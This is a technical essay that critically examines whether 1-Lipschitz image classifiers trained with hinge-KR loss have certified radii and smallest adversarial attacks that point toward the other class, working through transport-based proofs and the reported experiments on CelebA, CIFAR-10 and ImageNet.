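Brau and colleagues' version also subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the loss, typically the same √2·L·ε as in the hinge loss. For two classes this gives t·log(1 + e^((m − gap)/t)), where m is the offset and t is the temperature as they define it. As t shrinks, this approaches the hinge loss. With m = 1, t = 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, it is 0.7001, compared with 0.7 for the hinge loss. Both losses therefore penalise gaps below a target, and the temperature determines how sharply the penalty stops there. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Béthune and colleagues could tune either loss toward accuracy or robustness.

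### Temperature as a Lipschitz constant

If multiplying a 1-Lipschitz score by τ is the same as having a score with Lipschitz constant τ, there is no need for two separate settings. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, absorb the temperature into the constant and train networks with L fixed at values from 1 to 128. On CIFAR-10 they report these percentages of test images, among others:

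| Lipschitz constant L | Correct | Correct and certified at radius 0.14 | Correct under attack at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
| 16 | 85.49 | 47.20 | 46.14 |
| 32 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 |
| 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |
| no constraint | 92.95 | – | 0.28 |

From L = 4 upward, accuracy rises and robustness falls, as expected. But L = 1 is worse than L = 4 in every column, so with this loss the tightest constraint lowers both accuracy and robustness. At L = 128, fewer than 1% of images can be certified at a radius of 0.14, yet about a third of the test images withstand a standard set of attacks at a radius more than three times as large. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so this doesn't prove that those images are safe. Still, it suggests that this network's certified radii are far below the true distances to the boundary, and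 that a tiny certified accuracy can be due more to loose certificates than to a lack of robustness.

By contrast, rescaling a network after training does not change any certified radius. The Lipschitz constant affects robustness only if it is enforced during training, when it changes where the decision boundary lies.

Chiron and colleagues instead use rescaling to choose L. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. A standard fix for a miscalibrated network is to divide its scores by a number T fitted on held-out images. If T is above 1, the network was overconfident. Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training, computes T after each pass through the data and replaces L with L/T. If L is 40 and T is 1.25, the next pass uses L = 32. When T settles at 1, the network needs no correction.

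On CIFAR-10 this process settled at about 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3% of one another. Training a 1-Lipschitz network and rescaling it doesn't recover this value, since the best correction factor for that network was only about 1.85. Chiron and colleagues prove that a self-calibrated constant exists if the trained scores vary continuously with L and networks are underconfident at small L and overconfident at large L, but they have no proof that there is only one. The constant also varies with the data. It was about 25 on CIFAR-100, and about 5 with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

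The calibrated network had 86.59% accuracy and 34.52% certified accuracy, averaged over three runs, although another result in the same paper for the same constant has only about 26% certified. Both certified figures are well below the 62.12% at L = 4. Adding an offset of 3 moved the calibrated network to 76.93% accuracy and 63.06% certified, close to what L = 4 achieves without these extra steps. The improvement was in calibration, where the average error fell from about 13 percentage points to about 1. Calibration is a reasonable way to pick a point on the curve if confidence matters, but it gives no particular reason to expect large radii, let alone attacks that make sense to a person.

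### What happens beyond the margin

The hinge loss is zero for any training point past m. Once every point is past m, small changes to the network leave the loss at zero, so training stops moving the boundary. The final boundary is wherever the optimiser had put it by then.

An image that lies 4 from the boundary has the same hinge loss whether its score is 1 or 4. The hinge loss thus guarantees a certified radius of m but does nothing to make the certificate match the true distance when that distance is larger. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher scores, but by less and less. Brau and colleagues explain that some newer losses deliberately weaken this reward so that training doesn't use the network's limited capacity on images whose certificates are already big enough.

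The consequence for the direction claim is more serious. The classifier on the imaginary map has an extra boundary two miles south of A, while a second classifier has only the boundary halfway to B. If each class is a single point, the margin is two miles, and both classifiers use the signed distance as their score, then A scores 2 on the first and 5 on the second, while B scores −5 on both. All four scores are at or past the margin, so both classifiers have a hinge loss of zero.

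The smallest attack on A goes two miles into empty countryside on the first classifier and five miles toward B on the second. The hinge loss does not favour the second classifier. Serrurier and colleagues add a loss term that is still affected by scores beyond the margin, and their argument about the direction of attacks depends on this term.

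## Why the smallest attack might point toward the other class

Suppose each class has a single training point, at (3, 0) for class +1 and (−3, 0) for class −1. The first coordinate, a, runs west to east, and the second, b, runs south to north. The points are 6 units apart, and the class −1 point is due west of the class +1 point. Let the margin be 1.

The score f = 0.333a + 0.943b is 1-Lipschitz, since 0.333² + 0.943² rounds to 1. It gives the eastern point a score of 1 and the western point a score of −1, so the hinge loss is zero. The smallest attack on the eastern point has length 1 and ends at (2.67, −0.94). It points about 70 degrees south of west and brings the point only a quarter of a unit closer to the other class.

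The hinge loss is also zero for the score f = a, whose smallest attack on the eastern point goes 3 units due west. The tilted score puts the two points 2 apart, while f = a puts them 6 apart, the most that a 1-Lipschitz score can achieve over a distance of 6. Among linear scores, only f = a and constant shifts of it reach this maximum. A loss that also rewards a large gap between the classes would therefore rule out the tilted score.

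### When the hinge loss is enough

If the margin were 3 instead of 1, the hinge loss alone would have determined the direction. Zero loss would require scores of exactly 3 and −3, so the score would have to fall at the maximum rate of 1 all the way from one point to the other.

If training reaches zero loss with margin m, the hinge loss forces the score to change fastest along the line between two opposing points only when they are exactly 2m apart. Zero loss is impossible if any pair is closer, and the score can change fastest in another direction if a pair is farther apart. Because distances vary across a data set but training uses one margin, at most the closest opposing pairs can be exactly 2m apart.

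A margin that no point can reach also fixes the direction. Each point's loss is then m − y f(x), with no cut-off at zero, so lowering the average loss is the same as widening the gap between the classes' average scores. But Serrurier and colleagues point out that this makes a weak classifier. Their hinge-KR loss keeps a moderate margin and rewards the gap separately:

(average score of class −1) − (average score of class +1) + λ · (average hinge loss).

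The difference between the averages is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) term. The user chooses λ, the weight on the hinge loss. At λ = 0 only the KR term remains, and as λ grows the loss behaves more like a pure hinge loss.

### How average scores relate to transport

The KR term gets its name from a theorem that connects it to optimal transport. Suppose the classes have equally many points and we pair each point x of class +1 with a point z of class −1. A 1-Lipschitz score satisfies f(x) − f(z) ≤ ‖x − z‖ for every pair, and averaging over the pairs gives

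(average score of class +1) − (average score of class −1) ≤ average distance within the pairs.

This is true of any pairing, including the optimal transport plan, which has the smallest average distance. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality adds that some 1-Lipschitz score reaches that smallest average exactly. For such a score, f(x) − f(z) must equal ‖x − z‖ in every pair of the plan, because no pair can exceed its distance to make up for a shortfall elsewhere. (If the classes differ in size, the plan can split points into fractions and pair those.)

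The optimal plan minimises total distance, so it doesn't always pair a point with its nearest neighbour in the other class. Suppose class +1 has points at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and class −1 has points at (1, 0) and (0, 3). Pairing (0, 0) with its nearest neighbour, (1, 0), leaves (2, 0) with (0, 3), for a total distance of 1 + 3.61 = 4.61. Pairing (0, 0) with (0, 3) and (2, 0) with (1, 0) gives 3 + 1 = 4, so this pairing is optimal even though (0, 3) is three times as far from (0, 0) as (1, 0) is.

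*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) used the KR term to generate images. One network produces artificial images, and another, the critic, learns to put the average scores of real and artificial images as far apart as possible. The gradient of the critic's score then guides changes to the generator, so the method already depended on that gradient pointing the right way. The paper argues that training the critic for longer makes the gradient more reliable.

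### Why the KR term alone classifies badly

Serrurier and colleagues trained a network on the KR term alone to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard toy problem called the two moons. They put the boundary midway between the two classes' average scores. Although the crescents are easy to separate by eye, the scores of the two classes overlapped, so the network mislabelled some points.

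An example with six points on a line shows why. The table gives the points' scores under the KR term alone and under the hinge-KR loss with m = 0.4 and λ above 2.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| KR term alone | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hinge-KR | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The largest possible gap between the average scores is 2.33, and only a score that rises at the full rate from 0 to 5 reaches it. Such a score is always higher at 3 than at 2, so it mislabels at least one of these two points, whatever constant we add to it. To label both correctly, the score has to dip between them. With m = 0.4, the dip reduces the gap from 2.33 to 1.73 and the average hinge loss from 0.3 to zero. Since the hinge loss is weighted by λ, the dip improves the training objective only if 0.3λ is more than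 0.6, which means λ must be more than 2.

Serrurier and colleagues obtained a nearly optimal boundary on the two moons by adding the hinge term. They also proved that a best hinge-KR score exists for every positive λ, and that finding it is still a transport problem, but one in which a point can have more than its normal weight, up to a limit that depends on λ. The transport plan can therefore include more of the closest pairs, which are the hardest to classify.

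In the six-point example, the ordinary plan has three pairs with a total distance of 7. Doubling the weight of the points at 2 and 3 allows four pairs (0 with 2, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 3 with 5) with a total distance of only 6.

### From transport partners to the smallest attack

Serrurier and colleagues (2021) proved that an optimal hinge-KR score has a gradient norm of 1 at almost every data point, but their experiments only suggested the gradient's direction. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) proved the direction. The proof starts with two transport partners, x from class +1 and z from class −1.

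1. The scores of the partners differ by exactly the distance between them: f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖. This is the equality from KR duality, and it also holds for the modified plan.
2. On the straight line from x to z, the score falls at a rate of exactly 1. It cannot fall faster anywhere, so if it fell more slowly on some stretch, the total drop would be less than the distance.
3. The gradient at x points directly away from z. The score changes at a rate of −1 in the direction of z, and a gradient with a norm of at most 1 can produce that rate only if it points exactly the opposite way.
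4. If both points have the correct label, the score is positive at x and negative at z, so it reaches zero at a distance of f(x) along the line. No attack shorter than |f(x)| can succeed, so this is the smallest one.

The smallest attack is therefore the step −f(x) times the gradient, as for a signed distance, and the certified radius at x is tight. This attack is also unique where the gradient exists. If the boundary were equally close in another direction, the score would have to fall at the full rate in that direction too, and the gradient cannot point directly away from both.

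The 2022 paper illustrates the result with two snowflake-shaped classes, one inside the other. Steps of this length from randomly chosen points landed on the network's learned boundary.

"Toward the other class" here means toward the transport partner. In the four-point example with m = 0.4, every best hinge-KR score falls as fast as the Lipschitz constraint allows from (0, 0) to its partner (0, 3), so a smallest attack on (0, 0) moves straight toward that partner. If the score at (0, 0) is 0.4, the attack ends at (0, 0.4), which is 1.08 from the nearest member of class −1, compared with 1 at the start. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that transport gives the smallest change on average over all pairs, which may not be the smallest for a given input.

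### Which conditions the proof needs

The fourth step requires correct labels. The 2021 paper has a theorem that the best score gives every point at least the required margin if the classes are more than 2m apart. (In its notation, the distance exceeds 2ε, the margin is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 1/ε, which is equivalent to a margin of ε for a 1-Lipschitz score.) Serrurier and colleagues state the same condition in the published conference version.

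The 2022 paper cites this theorem but gives the condition as m < 2ε, where ε now stands for the distance between the classes. The original condition amounts to m < ε/2, so the factor of 2 is on the wrong side. The two points of the opening example are 6 apart, so a margin of 11 satisfies m < 2ε. But with that margin, any two scores that differ by 6 and lie between −11 and 11 minimise the loss, including 7 and 1, which put both points in class +1. This error doesn't affect the four steps, because they only need the labels to be right.

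The original theorem also needs a condition on λ. It allows any λ ≥ 0, but λ = 0 leaves only the KR term, which fails on the two moons. Small positive values can also fail. In the six-point example, the classes are 1 apart, more than 2m = 0.8, yet the best score mislabels a point whenever λ < 2. The proof assumes that giving points extra weight can only increase the transport cost, but in this example the extra weight reduces it. For a finite training set whose classes are far enough apart, a large enough λ always works, but how large depends on the data.

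If the classes overlap, no classifier can label every input correctly, so the fourth step fails for some of them. Serrurier and colleagues say their experiments suggest that the result probably still holds, but they have no proof.

The third step assumes that the gradient exists at x. A Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere, so if the data are spread continuously over a region, the chance of drawing a point without one is zero. But a training set is finite, and the gradient may not exist at any of its points.

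For example, let the score be 3 minus the distance to the eastern point (3, 0). The two original training points then score 3 and −3, so the gap is the full 6 and the hinge loss with m = 1 is zero, its minimum. The graph of the score is a cone with its tip at the eastern point, where there is no gradient. The boundary is a circle of radius 3 around that point, so an attack of length 3 reaches it in any direction, including due east. Minimizing the loss guarantees that the smallest attack points west only if we restrict ourselves to linear scores.

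The plan can also split a point x between several partners. If two partners lie in different directions, the score falls at the full rate toward both, so it has no gradient at x. The direction claim then holds only in a weaker form, because a smallest attack can move toward either partner but the gradient no longer identifies the direction. For real data sets, Serrurier and colleagues count the partner with the largest share as the transport partner.

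The theorem applies to test images only if the score is optimal for the whole distribution they come from. A score that is optimal for a finite training set must fall at the full rate only on the lines between partners, and a test image usually lies on none of them.

The theorem is also limited to two classes. A hinge-KR network for the ten digits computes ten scores, each separating one digit from all the others. The boundary between 3 and 7 is where those two scores are equal, so the direction of the smallest attack depends on the difference between their gradients rather than on either gradient alone.

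### Nearly optimal scores

Training only approximates the best score, and a score very close to the best can still have its smallest attack in the wrong direction. In the two-point example, let f be the smaller of a and b + 2.9. This score is 1-Lipschitz and gives the two points 2.9 and −3. The hinge loss is zero and the gap is 5.9, 98% of the maximum. But the smallest attack on the eastern point goes due south and ends at (3, −2.9).

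With 2.999 in place of 2.9, the gap is only 0.001 below the maximum and the attack still goes south. If we replace b + 2.9 with 5.9 − a, the attack goes due east, directly away from the other class. So even when the loss is close to its minimum, the attack at a particular point may not go toward the other class.

The KR term penalises the wrong direction more when a class fills a region. If class +1 were a round cluster of radius 1 centred on (3, 0), redirecting the attacks on all its members southward in this way would lower the class's average score by at least 1.4, enough for a noticeable penalty. The protection this gives in practice depends on how spread out a class is relative to its distance from the other class.

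The weight λ also matters. A shortfall of 0.1 in the gap adds 0.1 to the loss, while an increase of 0.1 in the average hinge loss adds 0.1λ. Serrurier and colleagues set λ to 50 in their 2021 experiments. In the 2022 paper it ranged from 5 for small pictures of clothing to 500 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A large λ protects accuracy, but it leaves a small share of the loss to the KR term, the part that fixes the direction for pairs beyond the margin.

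In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) built test cases with a known answer to measure how far trained critics fall short. They chose a 1-Lipschitz function made of several cones, worked out the lines along which it falls at the maximum rate, and moved points along those lines. This function is an optimal score for separating the original points from the moved ones, so they could compare its gradient with a trained critic's. Some test cases used colour images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. One of the training methods they considered uses orthogonal weights and GroupSort, as hinge-KR networks do.

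None of the critics estimated the transport distance accurately in high dimensions, but many gave what Korotin and colleagues call a "meaningful approximation" of the gradient. The evidence is thus more favourable on direction than on distance. It supports the direction claim for classifiers only indirectly, because these critics had no hinge term and the target points came from a formula instead of a second class of photographs.

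*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) also concludes that critics do not approximate the true transport distance between two distributions. It argues that no efficient approximation is possible because it would take too many samples. Critics that came closer to the transport distance between small batches of images led to worse generated pictures. These results leave open whether the gradient points the right way, but they make it unlikely that a network trained on photographs reaches the exact optimum that the proof assumes. For a network that doesn't reach it, the direction claim can be at most approximately true, and only experiments can show how close the approximation is.

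### Where the attack stops

Even if every condition holds, the smallest attack goes only as far as the boundary. The fraction of the way it covers from x to its partner z is

f(x) / (f(x) − f(z)).

In the 2021 paper, Serrurier and colleagues place this in-between end point halfway along the transport plan. It is exactly halfway only if the two partners' scores have equal size and opposite sign. The score f = a in the two-point example meets this condition, but the loss does not require it.

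The score f = a − 2 gives the eastern point 1 and the western point −5. The gap is still 6 and the hinge loss with m = 1 is still zero, so this score is as good as f = a. The smallest attack on the eastern point now moves it only a sixth of the way to its partner, while the smallest attack on the western point moves it five sixths of the way.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the gradient of a network trained this way as pointing toward a member of the opposite class, "a counterfactual". The direction is right under the conditions above, but the smallest attack stops before reaching that member. If the partner of a handwritten 3 is a certain 7, every pixel halfway between them is the average of its values in the two pictures. The resulting image shows the 3 and the 7 superimposed, each at half strength.

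To get a picture of a 7, we have to continue beyond the boundary. In the 2021 paper, Serrurier and colleagues take a step of twice the score, which they expect to reach the partner. In the two-point example, this works for f = a, where the eastern point has a score of 3 and its partner is 6 away. For f = a − 2, the score is 1, so the step is 2, which crosses the boundary but stops 4 units short of the partner. The 2022 paper says only that the distance to the partner is at least |f(x)|. The altered pictures it presents as counterfactual explanations also come from steps beyond the boundary, rather than from smallest attacks.

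## What attacks on these networks look like in experiments

Serrurier and colleagues tested the hinge-KR loss on deciding whether the person in a photograph wears eyeglasses, a task where anyone can judge the result of an attack. They used 128 × 128 pixel portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 16,914 for training and the same number for testing. In both sets, 38% of the people wear glasses.

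They trained networks of the same convolutional design in five ways:

- adversarial training, which has no Lipschitz constraint and instead includes attacked pictures in the training data;
- a Lipschitz constraint with ReLU and cross-entropy;
- a Lipschitz constraint with GroupSort and cross-entropy;
- a Lipschitz constraint with GroupSort and hinge loss, with a margin of 1;
- a Lipschitz constraint with GroupSort and hinge-KR loss, with a margin of 1 and λ = 50.

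The ReLU network never converged on this task. The last two networks differ only in the KR term, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of its effect.

### Accuracy under attack

The simplest attack takes a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves back within the permitted distance whenever a step exceeds it. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each network still labelled correctly.

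| Attack | L2 length | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Hinge-KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.04 | 94.51 | 97.2 | 96.07 |
| Single step | 2 | 90.52 | 81.40 | 86.79 | 87.44 |
| PGD | 2 | 81.98 | 84.17 | 88.65 | 88.75 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 32.14 | 79.02 | 80.80 | 88.62 |
| Single step | 5 | 82.96 | 43.90 | 37.70 | 64.01 |
| PGD | 5 | 61.35 | 48.02 | 34.90 | 69.79 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 13.17 | 32.81 | 29.46 | 56.44 |

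Adding the KR term to hinge loss lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about one percentage point. Under PGD at length 2, the two networks are almost equally accurate, but at length 5 the hinge-KR network classifies twice as many pictures correctly. We would expect this because the KR term keeps rewarding higher scores beyond the margin.

The adversarially trained network does best against the single-step attack, which Serrurier and colleagues say it was designed to resist, but it fails badly against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Judging it by PGD alone would have been misleading, and the same may be true of the other networks.

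These results also cover only particular attacks and are not certificates, and the absolute numbers are less impressive than the comparison. The hinge-KR network is right on only 56.44% of the test pictures under the Carlini-Wagner attack at length 5, while a program that always answered "no glasses" would be right on 62% under any attack.

### What happened to the faces

Serrurier and colleagues used a fourth method, DeepFool, to see what the attacks do. DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps to its estimated position. They set it to stop just past the real boundary, so the pictures show something close to the smallest successful attack on each face.

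On the adversarially trained network, the changes were barely detectable. On the 1-Lipschitz networks with cross-entropy or hinge loss, they were easier to see, but the researchers still called them "hard to interpret and sometimes meaningless". They considered only the hinge-KR network's changes structured and interpretable. On that network, the attack added noise around the eyes and at the top of the nose if the person had no glasses, and tended to erase the glasses in the same places if the person wore them.

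This is the most important result for the appearance claim, which it both supports and limits. The hinge-only network had the same kind of Lipschitz constraint and the same margin, yet its attacks did not look like the other class. So a Lipschitz constraint with hinge loss is not enough to guarantee that resemblance, even on a task with an obvious visual feature. The KR term seems to make the difference, as the transport proof would suggest.

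It is harder to judge how much difference it makes. The attacks on the hinge-KR network were probably larger, since more of its images withstood attacks of any given size, and a larger change is easier to see whatever its direction. A fairer comparison would show changes of equal size on both networks.

Where a change falls in the picture also matters. A portrait of this size has 49,152 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of length 5 spread evenly over all the values alters each by about 0.02, which is hard to notice. The same length confined to 1,000 pixels around the eyes alters each value there by about 0.09. Concentrating the change could therefore be enough to make an attack visible, and a viewer who knows the task is about glasses may well see a smudge around the eyes as a pair.

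The conclusion is stronger than the descriptions of the pictures. "Adds noise around the eyes" is not the same as drawing glasses, and the researchers judged the pictures themselves. A stricter test would show the altered faces to people who hadn't seen the originals and ask whether the person wears glasses.

Serrurier and colleagues also show faces changed by moving them along the gradient by twice the score. They found these changes similar to the DeepFool ones and "even more meaningful". The similarity supports the direction claim, since DeepFool finds its changes by a separate search. But the more convincing pictures come from the longer step rather than the smallest attack.

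### Do all attacks take the same route?

Serrurier and colleagues infer that the best attacks on a hinge-KR network are all the same attack, a move along the gradient, because the accuracy table shows similar accuracy whichever method the attacker uses. In their 2022 paper, they make the stronger claim that all the earlier attacks are equivalent to this single step.

With perturbations of length 2, the three attacks leave the hinge-KR network with between 87.44% and 88.75% accuracy, a spread of 1.3 points. The spread is 5.2 points for the network trained with cross-entropy and 7.9 points for the one trained with hinge loss alone.

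At length 5, accuracy on the hinge-KR network ranges from 56.44% to 69.79% depending on the attack, a spread of 13.4 points, compared with 8.2 points on the hinge-only network. If similar accuracy were a sign that the attacks coincide, the hinge-only network would be the better example of it at this length.

The order of the results also raises a problem for the inference. On an ideal hinge-KR network, the gradient points along the shortest way to the boundary, so no other attack of the same length should succeed where a step along the gradient fails. But Carlini-Wagner fooled the network on an additional 7.6% of the test pictures compared with the gradient step. For at least that many pictures, either the gradient did not point along the shortest route, or the step of length 5 overshot and ended up back on the original side of the boundary.

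PGD fooled fewer images than the single-step attack, although it could have followed the same path in smaller steps, so it was probably not run at full strength. The 69.79% figure therefore overstates the network's robustness, and 56.44% is safer to quote.

Even identical accuracies under two attacks would be weak evidence that the attacks are similar, because each could fool the network on 12% of the pictures by changing quite different pixels. Measuring the angle between each successful attack and the gradient would test the inference directly. From the table alone, we can conclude at most that the gradient is a good guide to short attacks on this network and a poorer guide to long ones.

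### Harder tasks

In the 2022 paper, Serrurier and colleagues compared hinge-KR networks with ordinary networks of matching size on four larger tests: FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes), 22 yes-or-no labels on CelebA faces, photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. They found the accuracy "comparable".

The two kinds of network were similarly accurate on clothing, at about 88.5% for both, and on cats and dogs, at 96% against 98%. On ImageNet, the hinge-KR network reached 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, and the ordinary network reached 75%. The hinge-KR networks took three to six times as long to train as ordinary ones.

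For the faces, accuracy is a poor measure because many of the labels are rare, so the paper reports how often each network recognises a feature that is present and how often it correctly rules out one that is absent. Averaged over the 22 labels, the hinge-KR network scores a little over 81% on both. In the paper's table, the ordinary network averages about 76% for features that are present and 94% for those that are absent. The hinge-KR network finds more of the rare features but raises many more false alarms.

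False positives affect whether a successful attack must look like the other class. The label "mustache" applies to 4% of the faces. Out of 1,000 people, the hinge-KR network would correctly apply it to about 34 of the 40 with mustaches, but also to about 230 of the 960 without. The "mustache" side of the boundary thus contains far more faces without mustaches than with them. A face just short of that boundary can cross it with little or no mustache added, through a slight change that makes it resemble the faces without mustaches already on the other side.

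The false alarm rate for glasses was 11%, compared with almost zero for the ordinary network. The 2021 network that had only this task did better, answering 96% correctly.

### Pictures from beyond the boundary

Serrurier and colleagues present altered pictures from all four data sets as counterfactual explanations. They make each one by moving the original x a multiple t of its score along the gradient:

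x − t · f(x) · ∇f(x).

On an ideal network, t = 1 gives the smallest attack, but the pictures all use a larger t: 10 for opening and closing mouths, 5 or 10 for hats, and 5, 10 or 20 for mustaches. If an ideal network gives a face a score of 0.5, the smallest attack has length 0.5, while t = 20 gives a change of length 10.

The researchers find that most of the results clearly show what would have to change. Closed mouths open, cheeks gain or lose colour, and blurred pictures become sharper.

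The gradient is computed once, at the original picture, so every value of t adds the same pattern at a different strength. Using a large t is a reasonable way to make the pattern visible. If it looks like a mustache at t = 20, the gradient is related to mustaches, which is good evidence for the direction claim. On an ideal network, though, the smallest attack adds the same pattern at a twentieth of that strength, and a viewer might not see it.

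The real boundary may also lie well beyond t = 1 because the certificates are loose. If so, the smallest attack would be stronger than this suggests. The paper doesn't give the t at which the label changed. The DeepFool faces of 2021 are better evidence for the claim about appearance, because those attacks stopped at the boundary.

The cat and dog example illustrates a different limitation. Serrurier and colleagues remark that the gradient shows the classifier doesn't need the full concept of a cat and relies mainly on eye colour and nose size. An attacker then only has to alter the eyes and nose. This moves the image toward the dog class for the network, but a person might not call the result a dog.

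The method mostly fails on ImageNet. The examples include turning a great grey owl into a bald eagle and one kind of butterfly into another. The researchers call the ImageNet results "less clear" in the main text and acknowledge in the appendix that the model doesn't produce significant counterfactual explanations there. They suspect that it is hard to define a transport plan for every pair among 1,000 classes.

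This is plausible because each score separates one class from all the others, so no part of the original loss is specifically about owls and eagles. That loss also reached only 72.2% accuracy on the clothing pictures. The researchers replaced it with one that gives more weight to the rival classes with the highest scores. For example, with the setting they used for clothing, three rivals scoring −0.2, −0.4 and −1 get weights of about 88%, 12% and almost zero.

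This raised accuracy on clothing to 88.6%, though the researchers say it also reduced robustness. The transport proof, already limited to two classes, doesn't cover a loss whose weights depend on the scores. The ImageNet network uses this newer loss, so no theorem guaranteed that attacks on it would move toward a particular class.

When the researchers follow the ImageNet network's gradient to build a typical picture of a class, they do get recognisable goldfish and butterflies. This shows that the network's scores respond to sensible features. But this method doesn't limit how far the image can change, so it doesn't show what a small change to an existing photograph looks like.

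### Measuring the gradient instead of looking at it

Example images can be cherry-picked, so Serrurier and colleagues also measured the gradients numerically. They used saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel and therefore which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

One of their measures, called fidelity, tests whether a map is true to the network. They divide the picture into squares, blank out a fifth of it or fill that fifth with noise, and record how far the score falls. They repeat this with different squares and calculate the correlation between the fall in the score and the importance that the map had assigned to the missing squares. These are the correlations for the version with noise:

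| Data set | Hinge-KR | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.156 | −0.001 |
| Faces (mustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 |

The hinge-KR maps are better in every row, but none is very good. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the score. For cats and dogs, the advantage is tiny.

Other measures mostly give similar results. The hinge-KR maps change less between nearby versions of a picture, and on faces they compress to 9.5 kilobytes on average, compared with 16.8 for the ordinary network, which suggests less noise. But the paper's claim that hinge-KR maps win on all the measures tested is too strong. One test starts from a blank picture, restores the most important pixels first and records how quickly the score recovers. On faces, the saliency map came last of six explanation methods in this test,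 for both the hinge-KR and ordinary networks. The researchers attribute this to starting from a blank picture.

A more telling experiment used images made of two blocks, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a meaningless pattern. A sensible attack should leave the meaningless block unchanged. Among the 10% of pixels ranked highest by the gradient map, only 1.8% fell in that block for a hinge-KR network, compared with 44.8% for an ordinary one. Among the top 30%, the shares were 32.9% and 48.4%. The hinge-KR network's strongest gradients are therefore almost all in the digit's block, but many of its weaker ones fall in the meaningless block.

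These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the KR term. The ordinary networks have no Lipschitz constraint, a different activation function and a different loss, so any of the three differences could be responsible for the improvement. Serrurier and colleagues mention earlier work by Thomas Fel and others that found better explanations on 1-Lipschitz networks trained without the hinge-KR loss. The 2022 paper doesn't include a comparison with a hinge-only network, which was the most informative comparison in the eyeglasses experiment.

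### Agreement with human attention

The most striking number in the 2022 paper concerns people. ClickMe is a data set of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures on which people have marked the parts that matter for recognising the object. Serrurier and colleagues measured how well saliency maps agree with these human maps, on a scale where 1 means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. They set their results beside existing ones for more than 100 other networks, including these:

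| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge-KR, larger version | 70.0 | 0.57 |
| Hinge-KR | 67.0 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74.8 | 0.33 |
| Swin | 85.2 | 0.03 |

The hinge-KR networks scored higher than every other network in the comparison, including one whose training explicitly rewarded agreement with people. A network with a noisy, meaningless gradient probably could not score this well.

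Agreement with ClickMe maps isn't evidence that a successful attack looks like the other class, because ClickMe records where people look in an unaltered photograph. Nobody in this comparison saw an attacked picture or said which class it resembled. A change confined to an owl's face would agree well with the human map whether it made the face look like an eagle's or merely scrambled it.

The saliency map also leaves out the sign of the gradient, so it shows that the score is sensitive to a pixel but not whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the score. Adding glasses to a face and removing them can therefore produce much the same map, although only one leads toward the other class.

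On ImageNet, the network that best matches people's judgments about where to look is the same kind of network that, as the researchers acknowledge, gives no significant counterfactuals on those photographs. Matching people on where to look therefore does not guarantee significant counterfactuals.

### Missing certificates

The 2022 paper calls its models the first large, provably 1-Lipschitz networks to match the state of the art on large problems. But it doesn't report certified radii or accuracy under attack for ImageNet, so we don't know how large a change the ImageNet network can withstand.

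The training settings give no reason to assume the certified radii are large. The margin on ImageNet was 0.05, and the researchers did not rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. If the values span about 255, as in the standard preprocessing for this type of network, a margin of 0.05 corresponds to only 0.0002 on the usual scale. An image could have zero hinge loss with a certified radius that small. The usual benchmark radius of 36/255 is 720 times larger. The KR term may have pushed the scores well past the margin, but it is impossible to tell how far without the scores.

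For cats and dogs, the margin was 18, or about 0.07 on the usual scale. For clothing and faces, the paper measures how long an attack must be when the attacker may change only the pixels that the map ranks as important. Attacks on the hinge-KR networks had to be about 1.9 times as long as on the ordinary network for clothing and 1.6 times as long for faces. This modestly supports the size claim, but part of the difference may come from the maps, since each network's own map determined which pixels the attacker could change.

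A smaller problem with the eyeglasses network's certificates is that its score is a good estimate of a safe distance, not a proven one. To make a convolution 1-Lipschitz, Serrurier and colleagues divide its weights by a factor that accounts for each pixel being used several times. For a 3 × 3 grid of weights, a factor of 3 is always safe. They instead use an average that takes the edges of the picture into account, and they acknowledge that it isn't a strict upper bound. For a layer 128 pixels wide, their factor is 2.98, so the layer's Lipschitz constant could exceed 1 by about half a percent. For a layer only 8 pixels wide, the factor is 2.75 and the constant could exceed 1 by 9%. These excesses multiply from layer to layer.

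## How the guaranteed radii compare with the distance between classes

Serrurier and colleagues published no certified radii for their ImageNet network, but other researchers have published them for similar networks. We can judge whether a radius is large by comparing it with the distance between images of different classes. As with the margin, two correctly labelled images of different classes can both have a certified radius of m only if they are at least 2m apart.

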